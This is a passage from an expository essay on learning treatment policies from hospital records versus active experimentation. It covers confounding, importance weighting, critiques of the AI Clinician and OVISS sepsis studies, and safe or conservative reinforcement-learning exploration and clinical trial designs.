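The combination lock shows why this is consistent with the exponential lower bounds. Suppose a learner has records of an active experimenter solving thousands of 20-step locks, each with a different path. If it imitates the experimenter's method on a new lock, it needs at most 20 failures to find the path and about 70 more patients to learn whether completing the protocol helps. It still can't solve the new lock from passive data about that lock, so the proofs hold. The learner has learned an active method from the records, but it needs permission to use that method on new patients.

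This requires records of someone experimenting well. If the recorded people only did what they already believed was best, a learner that imitated them would do the same.

Later studies have extended and qualified the result. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a network on records from many tasks to predict the best action in each. On a new task, the network explored when it could collect its own data and acted cautiously when it had only a fixed dataset. However, this method required knowing the best action for each training task.

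Training on ordinary text taught models to explore less reliably. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models explore in simple problems where they repeatedly choose between a few options with unknown rewards. Among the models and prompts they tried, only GPT-4 explored well, and only when it reasoned step by step and received a summary of its past results. These models are now old, and newer ones may not need such help. In *EVOLvE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) found that training language models on records of a good exploration algorithm improved their exploration, which supports Lampinen and colleagues' main point.

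## What hospital records and other logs of human decisions can show

The proofs in earlier sections assume that the data include everything that influenced the recorded actions. That is usually true of a computer agent's log, but a doctor may act on a patient's colour or a relative's account of the illness, and these may not be recorded. Off-policy evaluation, which uses records to test a new policy, also becomes much harder as the number of decisions grows.

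### When unlimited data cannot reveal the better action

RL Theory gives an example of a hidden confounder with one decision and two actions. In a medical version, 90% of patients have a common type of infection and 10% have a rare type. Drug A cures everyone with the common type and nobody with the rare one, and drug B does the reverse. Write Z = 1 for the rare type and Z = 0 for the common one, and a = 1 for drug B and a = 0 for drug A. The reward, 1 for a cure, is

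$$R(a) = aZ + (1-a)(1-Z)$$

Given to every patient, drug A would cure 90% and drug B would cure 10%.

Suppose doctors recognise the type and always choose the right drug, but never write it down. Out of 10,000 records, about 9,000 show drug A followed by a cure, and about 1,000 show drug B followed by a cure. Both drugs appear to work every time.

Suppose instead that drug B cures both types, while drug A still fails on the rare one. If doctors choose as before, the records are the same, but drug B is now the better drug to give everyone. No method can distinguish these two situations, however many records it has. Both drugs appear often in the records, so poor coverage isn't the cause. In the first situation, the doctors also do better than any policy that relies on the records, because they cure everyone and the best such policy cures 90%.

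A confounder can also make the better action look worse. In this invented example, a drug raises survival from 40% to 60% in severe cases and from 90% to 95% in mild ones. Doctors give it to most patients with severe cases and few with mild ones.

| | Severe cases surviving | Mild cases surviving | All patients surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 540 of 900 | 95 of 100 | 635 of 1,000 |
| No drug | 40 of 100 | 810 of 900 | 850 of 1,000 |

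If the records include severity, an analyst can compare patients within each severity column and see that the drug helps. If they don't, the analyst has only the last column, where the drug seems to lower survival by 21.5 percentage points. Data from more patients would reduce the random error in this estimate but not the bias from omitting severity.

The remedy in RL Theory is to record each decision together with the information used to make it. It is too late to do this for old records. No statistical test can establish that every confounder was measured, as Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, so someone who knows the disease has to argue that they all were.

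Even a recorded confounder can be lost when an analyst reduces a patient's history to a manageable state. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the measurements of sepsis patients into 100 groups and learned a treatment policy. When they repeated the sorting from different random starting points, with the same patients and algorithm, the new policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices.

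### Importance weighting

Suppose now that nothing is hidden. To estimate how patients would fare under a new policy, the standard approach is *importance weighting*, also known as importance sampling. It gives each recorded patient a weight according to how likely the patient's treatments would have been under the new policy, compared with how likely they were under the doctors' policy:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

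If doctors give a certain dose to 20% of patients in a given state and the new policy would give it to 60%, each recorded patient in that state who received it gets a weight of three. The new policy's estimated value is the average of each patient's weight times their outcome. This estimate is correct on average if the probabilities are right and doctors sometimes take each action that the new policy would take.

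If a new policy always picks the same action in a given state, every patient whose doctor ever chose a different action gets a weight of zero. If doctors choose the policy's action at 80% of steps, independently from step to step, then 0.8^20, or 1.15%, of patients match the policy over 20 steps. That is about 115 of 10,000 patients, each with a weight of about 87.

The variance follows from the same calculation. Let p be the probability of agreement at one step. The ratio for that step is 1/p with probability p and zero otherwise, so its mean is 1 and the mean of its square is 1/p. Over H independent steps, these multiply:

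$$\operatorname{Var}(w) = \left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{H} - 1$$

The variance therefore grows exponentially with the horizon unless the doctors always agree with the new policy. The table shows how many of 10,000 patients would have treatment that matches the new policy.

| Steps | 95% agreement | 80% agreement | 50% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 | 8,000 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 7,738 | 3,277 | 313 |
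| 13 | 5,133 | 550 | 1 |
| 20 | 3,585 | 115 | 0.01 |
| 40 | 1,285 | 1 | 0.00000001 |

Suppose 80% of patients would survive under the new policy, and the recorded decisions agree with that policy 80% of the time at each of 20 steps. Estimating the survival rate to within a standard error of one percentage point then takes about 690,000 records. If the hospital could treat patients under the policy and count the survivors, 1,600 patients would be enough.

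*Weighted importance sampling* reduces the variance by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. In this example, the estimate becomes the survival rate among the 115 patients who match, and its standard error falls from about 8 percentage points to 4. However, the estimate is somewhat biased when few patients match. Other methods use a model of the patients to predict the missing outcomes, which reduces the variance further but adds any errors in the model to the estimate.

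In explaining why it does not use such estimates, *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) raises another difficulty that arises with human decisions. Nobody knows the probabilities with which doctors choose treatments, so analysts have to estimate them, and the errors multiply across steps. If every estimated probability is 10% too low, a weight over 20 steps comes out about eight times too large.

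### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn treatment from hospital records is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. They developed it on 17,083 admissions to one Boston hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units. For each four-hour block, they used 48 variables to assign the patient to one of 750 states. The actions were 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Survival earned a reward of 100 and death a penalty of 100.

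They used a plug-in method, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, and evaluated the resulting policy with weighted importance sampling. To avoid weights of zero, they softened the policy so that it took its preferred action 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% among the others. This technically keeps every patient in the calculation but changes little. If 24 other actions share the 1% equally, one disagreement with the policy's preferred action makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than a match would, other things being equal.

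Komorowski and colleagues built 500 models and chose the one with the best lower confidence bound on held-out Boston patients. On the separate test data, this model, the AI Clinician, had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. It recommended less fluid on average than the doctors gave, and recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with the doctors' 17%. Patients whose doses came closest to its recommendations had the lowest mortality. The researchers concluded that its choices were on average reliably better than the doctors', but called for clinical trials.

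The size of the estimated gain is a reason to doubt it. Even without discounting, a value of 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of about 8%, half of the 16% recorded in the test hospitals. The same paper notes that attempts to develop new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had failed for 10 to 15 years.

The number of informative patients may also have been very small. Doctors gave close to the recommended amount of fluid only 36% of the time. If agreement were independent between steps, fewer than one of the 79,073 patients would be expected to match for 13 steps in a row. It isn't independent, so there must have been more matches, but the matching patients would tend to be of a particular kind.

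### What the critics found

*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) points out a warning sign in the original results, where a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. Only patients who received neither treatment match this policy, and they were already less ill. Very sick patients almost always receive treatment, so their deaths count against the doctors but hardly count against a policy that would have left them untreated.

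Jeter and colleagues argued that the AI Clinician benefited from the same effect, since hard cases could drop out of its evaluation when its choices differed from the doctors'. They also objected to the four-hour blocks, because a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover on vasopressors within one block. The data then show a patient with normal pressure receiving the drug.

They tried to reproduce the method on 5,366 patients and described one patient for whom their version recommended no treatment during hours of low blood pressure. This is the weaker part of their case because a single patient is little evidence, and their version used different patients, hourly blocks and their own code.

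Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed about why the zero-drug policy scored well but denied that this explained their own result. The AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor than the doctors gave, so it was far from a zero-drug policy. That is a fair answer to the narrow charge, but it doesn't show that the patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's recommendations were typical, and the reply gives no count of them.

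The reply also reports that simulated patients under the doctors' policy had a death rate of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the records. This supports the model's predictions about ordinary care, but the AI Clinician's value depends on what happens when treatment changes. In 237 of the 750 states, at most 5% of the recorded decisions matched the AI Clinician's choice. Komorowski and colleagues described the system as a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" to direct treatment. Wighton had been less cautious in the university's announcement, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, writing that the system "was found to predict the best treatment strategy for patients".

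Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's creators (Komorowski, Celi and Faisal), did report such a count for a similar policy, learned from 19,275 sepsis patients at the same Boston hospital. Of the 3,855 patients in the test set, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. Their stays lasted 3.7 blocks on average, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy of always taking the doctors' most common action matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

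Their policy also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm chose an option that doctors had hardly tried on them. A pessimistic method would guard against this mistake but would not remove a hidden confounder.

Gottesman and colleagues also tested the argument that patients do best when their doses match the policy's. They plotted mortality against the difference between the given and recommended doses and found the expected U shape, with mortality lowest at zero. But they got the same shape for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses, and most of the dose categories lie close to zero, so the patients with large differences are mainly very sick. Such a curve is therefore poor evidence for a policy,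 though this does not prove that the AI Clinician's own curve was an artefact.

Researchers can find out how far off such estimates are by running the policy in a simulator. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment by Oberst and Sontag in which both weighted importance sampling and a learned model overestimated how well a sepsis treatment policy would do, and the policy then did badly on simulated patients. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) found that, in a diabetes simulator, sorting measurements into fixed time blocks made learned policies perform significantly worse in live use, and that standard off-policy evaluation could fail to detect the decline.

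### Three questions for a study of records

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, turned these problems into three questions for readers of such studies.

- Did the algorithm have access to every variable that influenced the doctors' decisions?
- How many patients effectively contributed to the evaluation, once those who did not match the policy are left out?
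- Will the policy behave as intended on future patients? A reward for good blood pressure alone, for example, could lead to harmful doses of vasopressors, and a policy may fail at another hospital or after standards of care change.

Hospital records are most reliable for refining existing practice, because policies close to the doctors' own match the treatments that more patients received.

### When to start vasopressin

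A long horizon is less of a problem for the OVISS study by Kalimouttou and colleagues. Each patient starts vasopressin at most once, so there are 121 possible courses over 120 hours (starting in a given hour or never), compared with 2^120 if each hour were an independent yes-or-no choice.

They learned a rule from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and tested it mainly on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. The rule recommended the drug for far more patients than doctors gave it to. It also recommended starting slightly earlier (a median of 4 hours after the onset of shock, compared with 5) and while patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine.

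The rule's estimated reward under weighted importance sampling was 31 higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). On the 628 held-out Californian patients alone, the interval ran from −48 to 129. In a separate regression that adjusted for recorded differences between patients, the odds of death were 19% lower when doctors acted as the rule recommended (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

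Exact matches were still uncommon. The rule would have started vasopressin in 8,884 of the external patients, but Kalimouttou and colleagues report 338 who received it in the hour the rule recommended, or at most about 4%.

They went further than the AI Clinician study in checking for hidden confounders. One check was the *E-value*, the smallest association that a hidden factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away the whole result. For a risk ratio r above 1, it is

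$$E = r + \sqrt{r(r-1)}$$

Death was common in these patients, so the usual approximation takes the square root of the odds ratio. The square root of 1/0.81 gives r = 1.11 and therefore E = 1.46, which matches the paper. A hidden variable that changed both the chance of following the rule and the risk of death by a factor of 1.46 could account for the entire association. By the same formula, a factor of about 1.27 would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

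Those are not large numbers for intensive care. The data did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control, for example by draining an abscess. Either could plausibly have an effect of this size.

Another check tested whether following the rule was associated with dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour, which it should not be. The odds ratio was 1.17, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.44. This is compatible with no association, but the interval is too wide to rule out a spurious effect as strong as the one reported for mortality.

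The mortality result also depended on choices in the analysis. It lost statistical significance when the researchers used two-hour blocks, gave every part of the reward equal weight, or reduced the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledged that confounding might have obscured the true effects and called for randomised trials.

*OVISS*, The Bottom Line's review of the study, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis had not found a significant reduction in deaths. Those trials did not test this rule, so they don't refute it, but they are a reason to expect a smaller benefit than the records suggest. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the intensive-care specialist Natalie Achamallah said that the OVISS study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions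 better than clinicians do.

### Tests on new patients

As of late 2026, no published randomised trial appears to have used either policy to guide treatment. The AI Clinician has come closest. According to Veeva's trial listing *AI Clinician XP2*, researchers first showed the AI Clinician's recommendations to off-duty clinicians, using batches of data from British patients. The next stage was to run it in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units. According to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, the OVISS researchers also plan to use their model in real clinical settings.

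Trials have tested simpler versions of the same ideas. SAEM's *The PRECISIO Pipeline* (2026), a conference abstract from May, reports that the AI Clinician recommended less fluid on average, but that randomised trials had found no difference in outcomes between generous and restrictive use of fluids in sepsis. *ARISE FLUIDS* (2026), a randomised trial, compares less fluid and early vasopressors with more fluid and later vasopressors. Such trials assign a general strategy to each group, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about a policy that chooses doses patient by patient.

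### Records compared with randomised experiments

For some other questions, researchers have both records and a randomised experiment, so they can measure the error in estimates made from the records. The classic example is hormone therapy after the menopause. Grodstein, Manson and colleagues followed about 70,000 American nurses for *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease* (2000). After adjustment for other known risks, women on hormone therapy had a 39% lower risk of major coronary disease than women who had never used it.

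The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned 16,608 women to oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo. Its 2002 report, *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women*, found a relative risk of coronary heart disease of 1.29 for women on hormones. The observational study's estimate of 0.61 was too low by a factor of about two, and wrongly indicated that hormones reduced the risk.

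Much of the error in the earlier analysis came from its choice of comparison rather than from hidden differences between the women. It had compared current users of hormones with women who had never taken them, and current users underrepresent women who had a heart attack soon after starting. *Observational Studies Analyzed Like Randomized Experiments* (Hernán, Alonso and colleagues, 2008) reanalyzed the nurses' data, comparing women who had just started therapy with women who had not. The relative risk was 1.42 for the first two years and 0.96 overall, although both estimates were uncertain.

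Advertising allows comparisons on a much larger scale. In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2019) used 15 randomised experiments on Facebook with 500 million user observations. They asked what analysts would have concluded from seeing only which users were shown an advertisement and what those users did. In half of the experiments, the estimated effect on purchases was wrong by a factor of three, whichever method they used. Most errors were overestimates.

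Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) extended this to 663 experiments in *Close Enough?*. They had more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user and tried two methods of adjustment. One used machine learning to predict who would see an advertisement and what they would do. The other compared users with similar predicted chances of seeing the advertisement. The table gives the median increase that advertisements caused, according to each approach.

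| Outcome | Randomised experiment | Machine-learning adjustment | Comparison of similar users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Intermediate steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The better method still overstated the typical effect by a factor of about three to five. Facebook's system shows advertisements to the people it expects to respond, much as doctors give a drug to patients they expect to need it. With so many users, chance accounts for very little of the error.

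Records sometimes give results close to those of randomized trials. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues, 2023) used insurance claims to imitate 32 drug trials. Its results had a correlation of 0.82 with those of the trials, and 0.93 for the 16 trials whose design the researchers could copy closely. Most advertising data and many records of intensive care treatment don't allow such a well-defined comparison between similar people.

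These comparisons mostly concern a single decision, such as whether to start a drug or show an advertisement. Their errors therefore reflect confounding and the choice of comparison group, not the error added by a long horizon. The advertising studies had samples large enough to make the bias obvious. A sepsis evaluation that rests on 25 matching patients could have a bias just as large, but the noise would hide it.

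## Experimenting when mistakes are costly

On the combination lock, a patient who received a wrong dose went back to usual care. Suppose instead that a wrong dose causes an injury. With two doses and 20 steps, a hospital that chooses every dose by coin flip injures all but about one patient in a million, and it needs about 71 million patients. An active learner injures at most one patient for each wrong dose on the path. With H steps and A doses, that is at most H(A − 1) patients, which is 20 in this example and 312 with 25 doses and 13 steps.

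An ethics committee may still prefer a fixed plan because it can read the whole plan before the first patient arrives. In the lock example, choosing a fixed plan would be disastrous. But a committee can also approve a rule for changing the plan and a limit on the harm.

Making the logging policy more cautious doesn't solve the problem. Suppose patients can safely decline the protocol at the start, and 95% of them do. Only 5% now face any risk, but the hospital needs 20 times as many patients, about 1.4 billion, to see the same 68 completed protocols. The number of injuries is still about 71 million.

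Doctors who always follow a safe habit injure nobody, but they learn nothing about the alternative. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) makes a similar point about linear formulas, where data from an existing policy may determine the weights only in some directions. For example, if doctors always raise the doses of two drugs together, their records can show the combined effect but not the effect of each drug.

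### What a safe learner cannot find out

Sometimes no order of experiments is safe enough. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner has no information about which is which. Trying an action risks permanent low reward, but avoiding it risks missing permanent high reward. Active collection doesn't help because the learner can't use what it learns from the first experiment to change the outcome.

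A learner can make progress if similar situations are about equally safe. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) gives a method for a robot exploring unknown terrain. The robot starts from a few states that it knows to be safe, and the method assumes a limit on how fast safety can change from one state to the next. The robot visits a new state only if that state is almost certainly safe and the robot can reach it safely and get back.

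Suppose a patient's blood pressure must stay at or above 65, and each extra unit of a drug lowers it by at most 2. If the pressure is 75 at a dose of 10, then any dose up to 15 is safe. If the pressure is then 73 at a dose of 15, the doctor can go up to 19. But suppose the pressure would fall below 65 at doses between 20 and 25 and recover at doses above 25. If the doctor can raise the dose only gradually, she can't safely reach those higher doses, even if one of them is the best treatment.

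Turchetta and colleagues proved that their method finds essentially every state that any safe method could reach. The method only works if it is known in advance where each action leads, which is realistic for a robot moving through mapped terrain but not for a patient receiving treatment. When the only informative path passes through unacceptable states, experimenters can accept some harm, find evidence elsewhere, or leave the question open.

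### Conservative bandits

In many cases the harm is tolerable if there isn't too much of it. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, considered a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. The company has a default action with average reward μ₀ and K alternatives. After every round t, the actions taken so far must satisfy

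$$\mu_{(1)} + \mu_{(2)} + \dots + \mu_{(t)} \ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t$$

where μ₍ₛ₎ is the average reward of the action taken in round s, and α is the share the company is willing to lose.

The learner treats the difference between the two sides as a budget. Suppose the default treatment cures 80% of patients and α is 0.1. Each patient on the default adds 0.08 to the budget. An untried treatment might cure nobody, so each patient who receives it could use up 0.72. The learner must therefore give nine patients the default before it can try the new treatment on one. Once the data show that the new treatment cures at least 60%, each use takes at most 0.12 from the budget, and three patients on the default are enough to allow two on the new treatment. If the data show that it cures more than 72%, using it no longer reduces the budget.

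With high probability, this method never breaks the constraint, and over n rounds its total loss compared with always taking the best action is about

$$\sqrt{nK} + \frac{K}{\alpha\,\mu_0}$$

apart from constants and logarithms. The first term is the usual cost of learning and the second is the price of caution. With four alternatives and a million patients, these come to 2,000 and 50. A simpler method first saves enough to cover everything it might lose and only then starts to learn. Its loss is about √(nK)/(αμ₀), or 25,000. Wu and colleagues also proved that no method can avoid the added term in the worst case, even if the constraint has to hold only at the end. The learner doesn't need to know μ₀ beforehand, and learning it hardly changes the bound.

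The constraint suits a company better than a hospital, because it lets one person's good result offset another's bad one and so doesn't protect each patient. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter version, which requires the average reward of each action to be at least (1 − α) times the default's. The learner can then no longer use earlier gains to offset the losses from a dangerous experiment.

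### Constraints over several decisions

When each patient needs several decisions, an action can be harmless now but lead to a dangerous state later. Returning to the default policy may not restore the budget, because the default might do badly from that state. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this by computing a pessimistic estimate of what each policy has earned, accounting for the state in which it started. The learner follows a new policy only if the estimated total stays above the required share of the default policy's total.

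If each patient is a separate episode, the number of episodes in which the learner uses the baseline grows only logarithmically, because each new patient starts afresh. In a task that never ends, the learner may need the baseline for about √T of T steps. In a simulated stock-keeping problem, an ordinary active algorithm often broke the constraint during the first 15,000 steps, while the conservative one never did.

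For tasks that never end, the proof assumes that every policy can eventually get from any state to any other. This excludes tasks where death or permanent injury is possible. The theorem therefore applies to a shop that orders too much stock, but not to the lock with injuries.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, required the expected reward in every episode to fall no more than κ below the baseline's. Their method mixes the baseline with a policy that explores more. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the constraint adds a loss of about H³SAΔ/κ², where Δ is how far the baseline falls short of the best policy. For a tabular problem the size of ICU-Sepsis and a κ of 0.02, this equals the loss from treating about 100 billion patients with the baseline instead of the best policy, so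 the guarantee is of no practical use there.

A constraint that must hold "in every episode" also protects each patient less than it seems to. Suppose the baseline saves 80% of patients, a new policy might save none, and the hospital will accept an expected survival of 78%. The hospital can satisfy the constraint by giving the new policy to one patient in 40, chosen by lottery. Every patient has an expected survival of at least 78% before the draw, but a patient chosen for the new policy may have no chance of surviving. In the lock example, such a lottery would spread the active learner's 88 patients among about 3,500, with the same maximum of 20 injuries.

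The method can also start without a written baseline if it has enough data from a safe policy. This is a good use for hospital records, which may be too narrow to identify the best treatment but still adequate for reconstructing an acceptable one as a starting point for experiments.

### Recent results on limiting harm directly

The methods above limit lost reward, while others measure harm separately and set a limit on it. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with high probability, a learner can keep expected total harm within the limit in every episode. The result applies to large problems where rewards and transitions are linear in known features, and the learner must already have a policy whose expected total harm is below the limit by some margin ξ.

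1. If the learner is still too unsure about the safe policy's own level of harm, it follows that policy and collects data.
2. Otherwise, it considers only policies whose harm is within the limit on a pessimistic estimate.
3. Among these, it follows the one with the best optimistic estimate of reward.

A smaller margin makes learning slower. Halving the margin ξ doubles the main term in the bound on lost reward and, in the simplest case, roughly quadruples the bound on the number of times the learner has to fall back on the safe policy.

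What if nobody knows a safe policy? Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, assume only that one exists. They count an action as unsafe if its expected harm exceeds a threshold, or if it can lead to a state from which no safe course remains. Their learner will take unsafe actions while it finds out which ones they are. Over K episodes, the total excess harm is at most about

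$$H\sqrt{SAK} + S^{2}AH^{2}$$

Once K is large, a hundred times as many patients means at most about ten times as much excess harm, so the average per patient falls. Zuo and colleagues also proved that no method can avoid the losses that come from identifying unsafe actions. However, safety limits can make the rest of the learning easier because they may rule out the actions with the most unpredictable results.

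*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confines safety violations to an initial phase. The bound on that phase's length does not grow with the total number of episodes, except for logarithmic factors, and with high probability every later policy is safe. If each episode is a patient, the first patients thus bear all the excess harm, which is efficient but may be hard to justify to them.

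*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) changes one policy in small steps. Each step uses up at most half of the safety margin that the learner is confident it has. If the starting policy has some margin, then with high probability so does every policy the learner tries.

Training in a simulator prevents injuries, but someone still has to show that the final policy is safe. According to *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026), a learner that can sample any state and action may need on the order of SA/((1 − γ)ρ²) samples to return a policy that strictly respects a limit on the probability of a bad event. Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, γ is the discount factor, and ρ is the room to spare under the limit. The bound holds even if all rewards are zero, so it comes from the safety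 requirement alone.

### Asking for help

A learner can also ask for help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) let it consult a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current state. They proved that, in general, the learner must either keep asking forever or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, both the need to ask and the added risk fade over time.

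The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to earning a high reward where errors can be permanent. The learner asks a mentor for help whenever its situation is unlike anything it has seen. Its average loss compared with the mentor goes to zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks.

Progress can be extremely slow, because the bound on total loss over T steps grows like

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

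where n is the number of dimensions of the state. With one measurement per patient, halving the bound on the average loss takes 16 times as many steps. With 14 measurements, as in the study of when to start vasopressin, it takes about a billion times as many.

The learner also only has to match the mentor, who may not be very good. Plaut and colleagues cite a result by Kosoy in which a learner eventually does better than its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. Like a good logging policy, such a mentor varies its actions enough for the learner to learn something new.

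The table leaves out constants and logarithms. Except in the last row, the guarantees hold with high probability, not with certainty.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it costs | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Total reward stays above a share 1 − α of the default's | Added loss of K/(αμ₀) | A default action |
| Garcelon and colleagues | The same over series of decisions | Up to √T baseline steps if the task has no end | A baseline policy; no permanent errors if the task has no end |
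| Li and colleagues | Expected reward in each episode is at most κ below the baseline's | Added loss of H³SAΔ/κ² | A safe policy, or enough data from one |
| Kitamura and colleagues | Expected harm is within the limit in each episode | Loss in proportion to 1/ξ | A policy that is safe by a margin ξ |
| Zuo and colleagues | Total excess harm grows like √K at most | Some harm above the limit while learning | Only that a safe policy exists |
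| Turchetta and colleagues | No visit to an unsafe state | Everything beyond an unsafe region stays unknown | Safe starting states, known transitions, gradual changes in safety |
| Plaut and colleagues | Average loss compared with a mentor goes to zero | Very slow progress with many measurements | A mentor and a measure of similarity |

### Trials for sequences of decisions

Medical trials designed for this problem mostly avoid the exponential growth by keeping the sequences short. In a *sequential multiple-assignment randomised trial*, or SMART, researchers may randomise a participant's treatment more than once. According to the protocol of *The Comprehensive Adaptive Multisite Prevention of University Student Suicide Trial*, someone who doesn't respond to a first randomly assigned treatment may be randomised again among several further treatments.

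*Interventions for methamphetamine use among people on methadone maintenance treatment in Vietnam* describes one such trial in 15 clinics. Half of the participants received 12 weeks of contingency management, which rewards people for staying off the drug. The rest received six weeks of it, followed by six weeks of group education. Their later treatment depended on how they had responded.

A standard SMART produces passive data, because the second random assignment depends on the participant's own response and not on other participants' results. With two stages and two options at each, there are only four treatment sequences. In *Adaptive dietary and exercise strategies for weight loss in Adults with Prediabetes*, everyone started on one of two diets, and those who had not responded by week 4 also received counselling on either exercise or the timing of meals. Non-responders had one chance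 in four of following any particular sequence and responders one in two, so the analysis weighted non-responders by 4 and responders by 2. This is importance weighting, but the weights are small and the researchers chose the probabilities.

The designers also list only acceptable treatments, which limits the harm but prevents a SMART from discovering a treatment nobody proposed. Comparing whole treatment sequences is rarely a SMART's main purpose. Of the 80 trials in *A review of use of external data and update on reporting standards*, 46 compared several sequences, but only 14 had this as a primary aim, while 65 mainly compared treatments at a given stage.

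*Micro-randomised trials* can have hundreds of decisions per person because each one matters so little. If an app sends a badly timed message, it is annoying, but the next one can be better. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* describes HeartSteps V1, a 42-day trial with 37 adults. Up to five times a day, an app decided at random whether to suggest a short walk, and it sent nothing if the person was already walking. That allows for up to 7,770 random decisions in total. The trial's successor ran for a year with an ethics board's approval, according to *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*.

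Such low stakes also make it easier to let an algorithm learn during the trial. Oralytics, an app for people at risk of dental disease, decides twice a day whether to send a prompt about brushing, and an electric toothbrush records the result (details in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*). *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) reports that the algorithm updated itself from incoming data during a registered trial. Researchers can therefore register such a trial without fixing every decision rule in advance.

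### From simulator to patients

For riskier treatments, developers can train a policy on a simulator and release it in stages. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* describes a system that learned insulin dosing from a model of patients. The researchers first tested it in simulation. They then compared its doses for hospital patients with those of junior and intermediate-level doctors, and had reviewers judge the results without knowing which were which. They used the system to treat 16 people only after it did better in both comparisons.

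Average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L during the trial, which met the target set in advance. Nobody had severe hypoglycaemia, the most dangerous result of too much insulin. But the trial had no control group, and glucose often falls when patients receive close attention in hospital. With sixteen patients, the trial was also too small to rule out rare harm. Even if 17% of patients were liable to have a severe episode, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the sixteen had one. The results justify a larger trial with a control group, and the researchers call for larger and more diverse studies.

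### A break-even rule

Whether an experiment is worth its harm depends partly on how many people will use the answer. As a rough rule, it is worthwhile if

$$p \times g \times N \ >\ n \times h$$

where p is the chance that the new policy is better, g the gain per person if it is, N the number of people affected later, n the number of participants, and h the average harm to each.

Suppose p = 0.2, g = 0.05, N = 10,000, n = 200 and h = 0.1, with gain and harm both measured in lives. The left side, pgN, is 100 and the right side, nh, is 20, so the experiment passes. If only 1,000 people are affected later, the left side falls to 10 and the experiment does not pass. The two sides are equal when 2,000 people are affected later.

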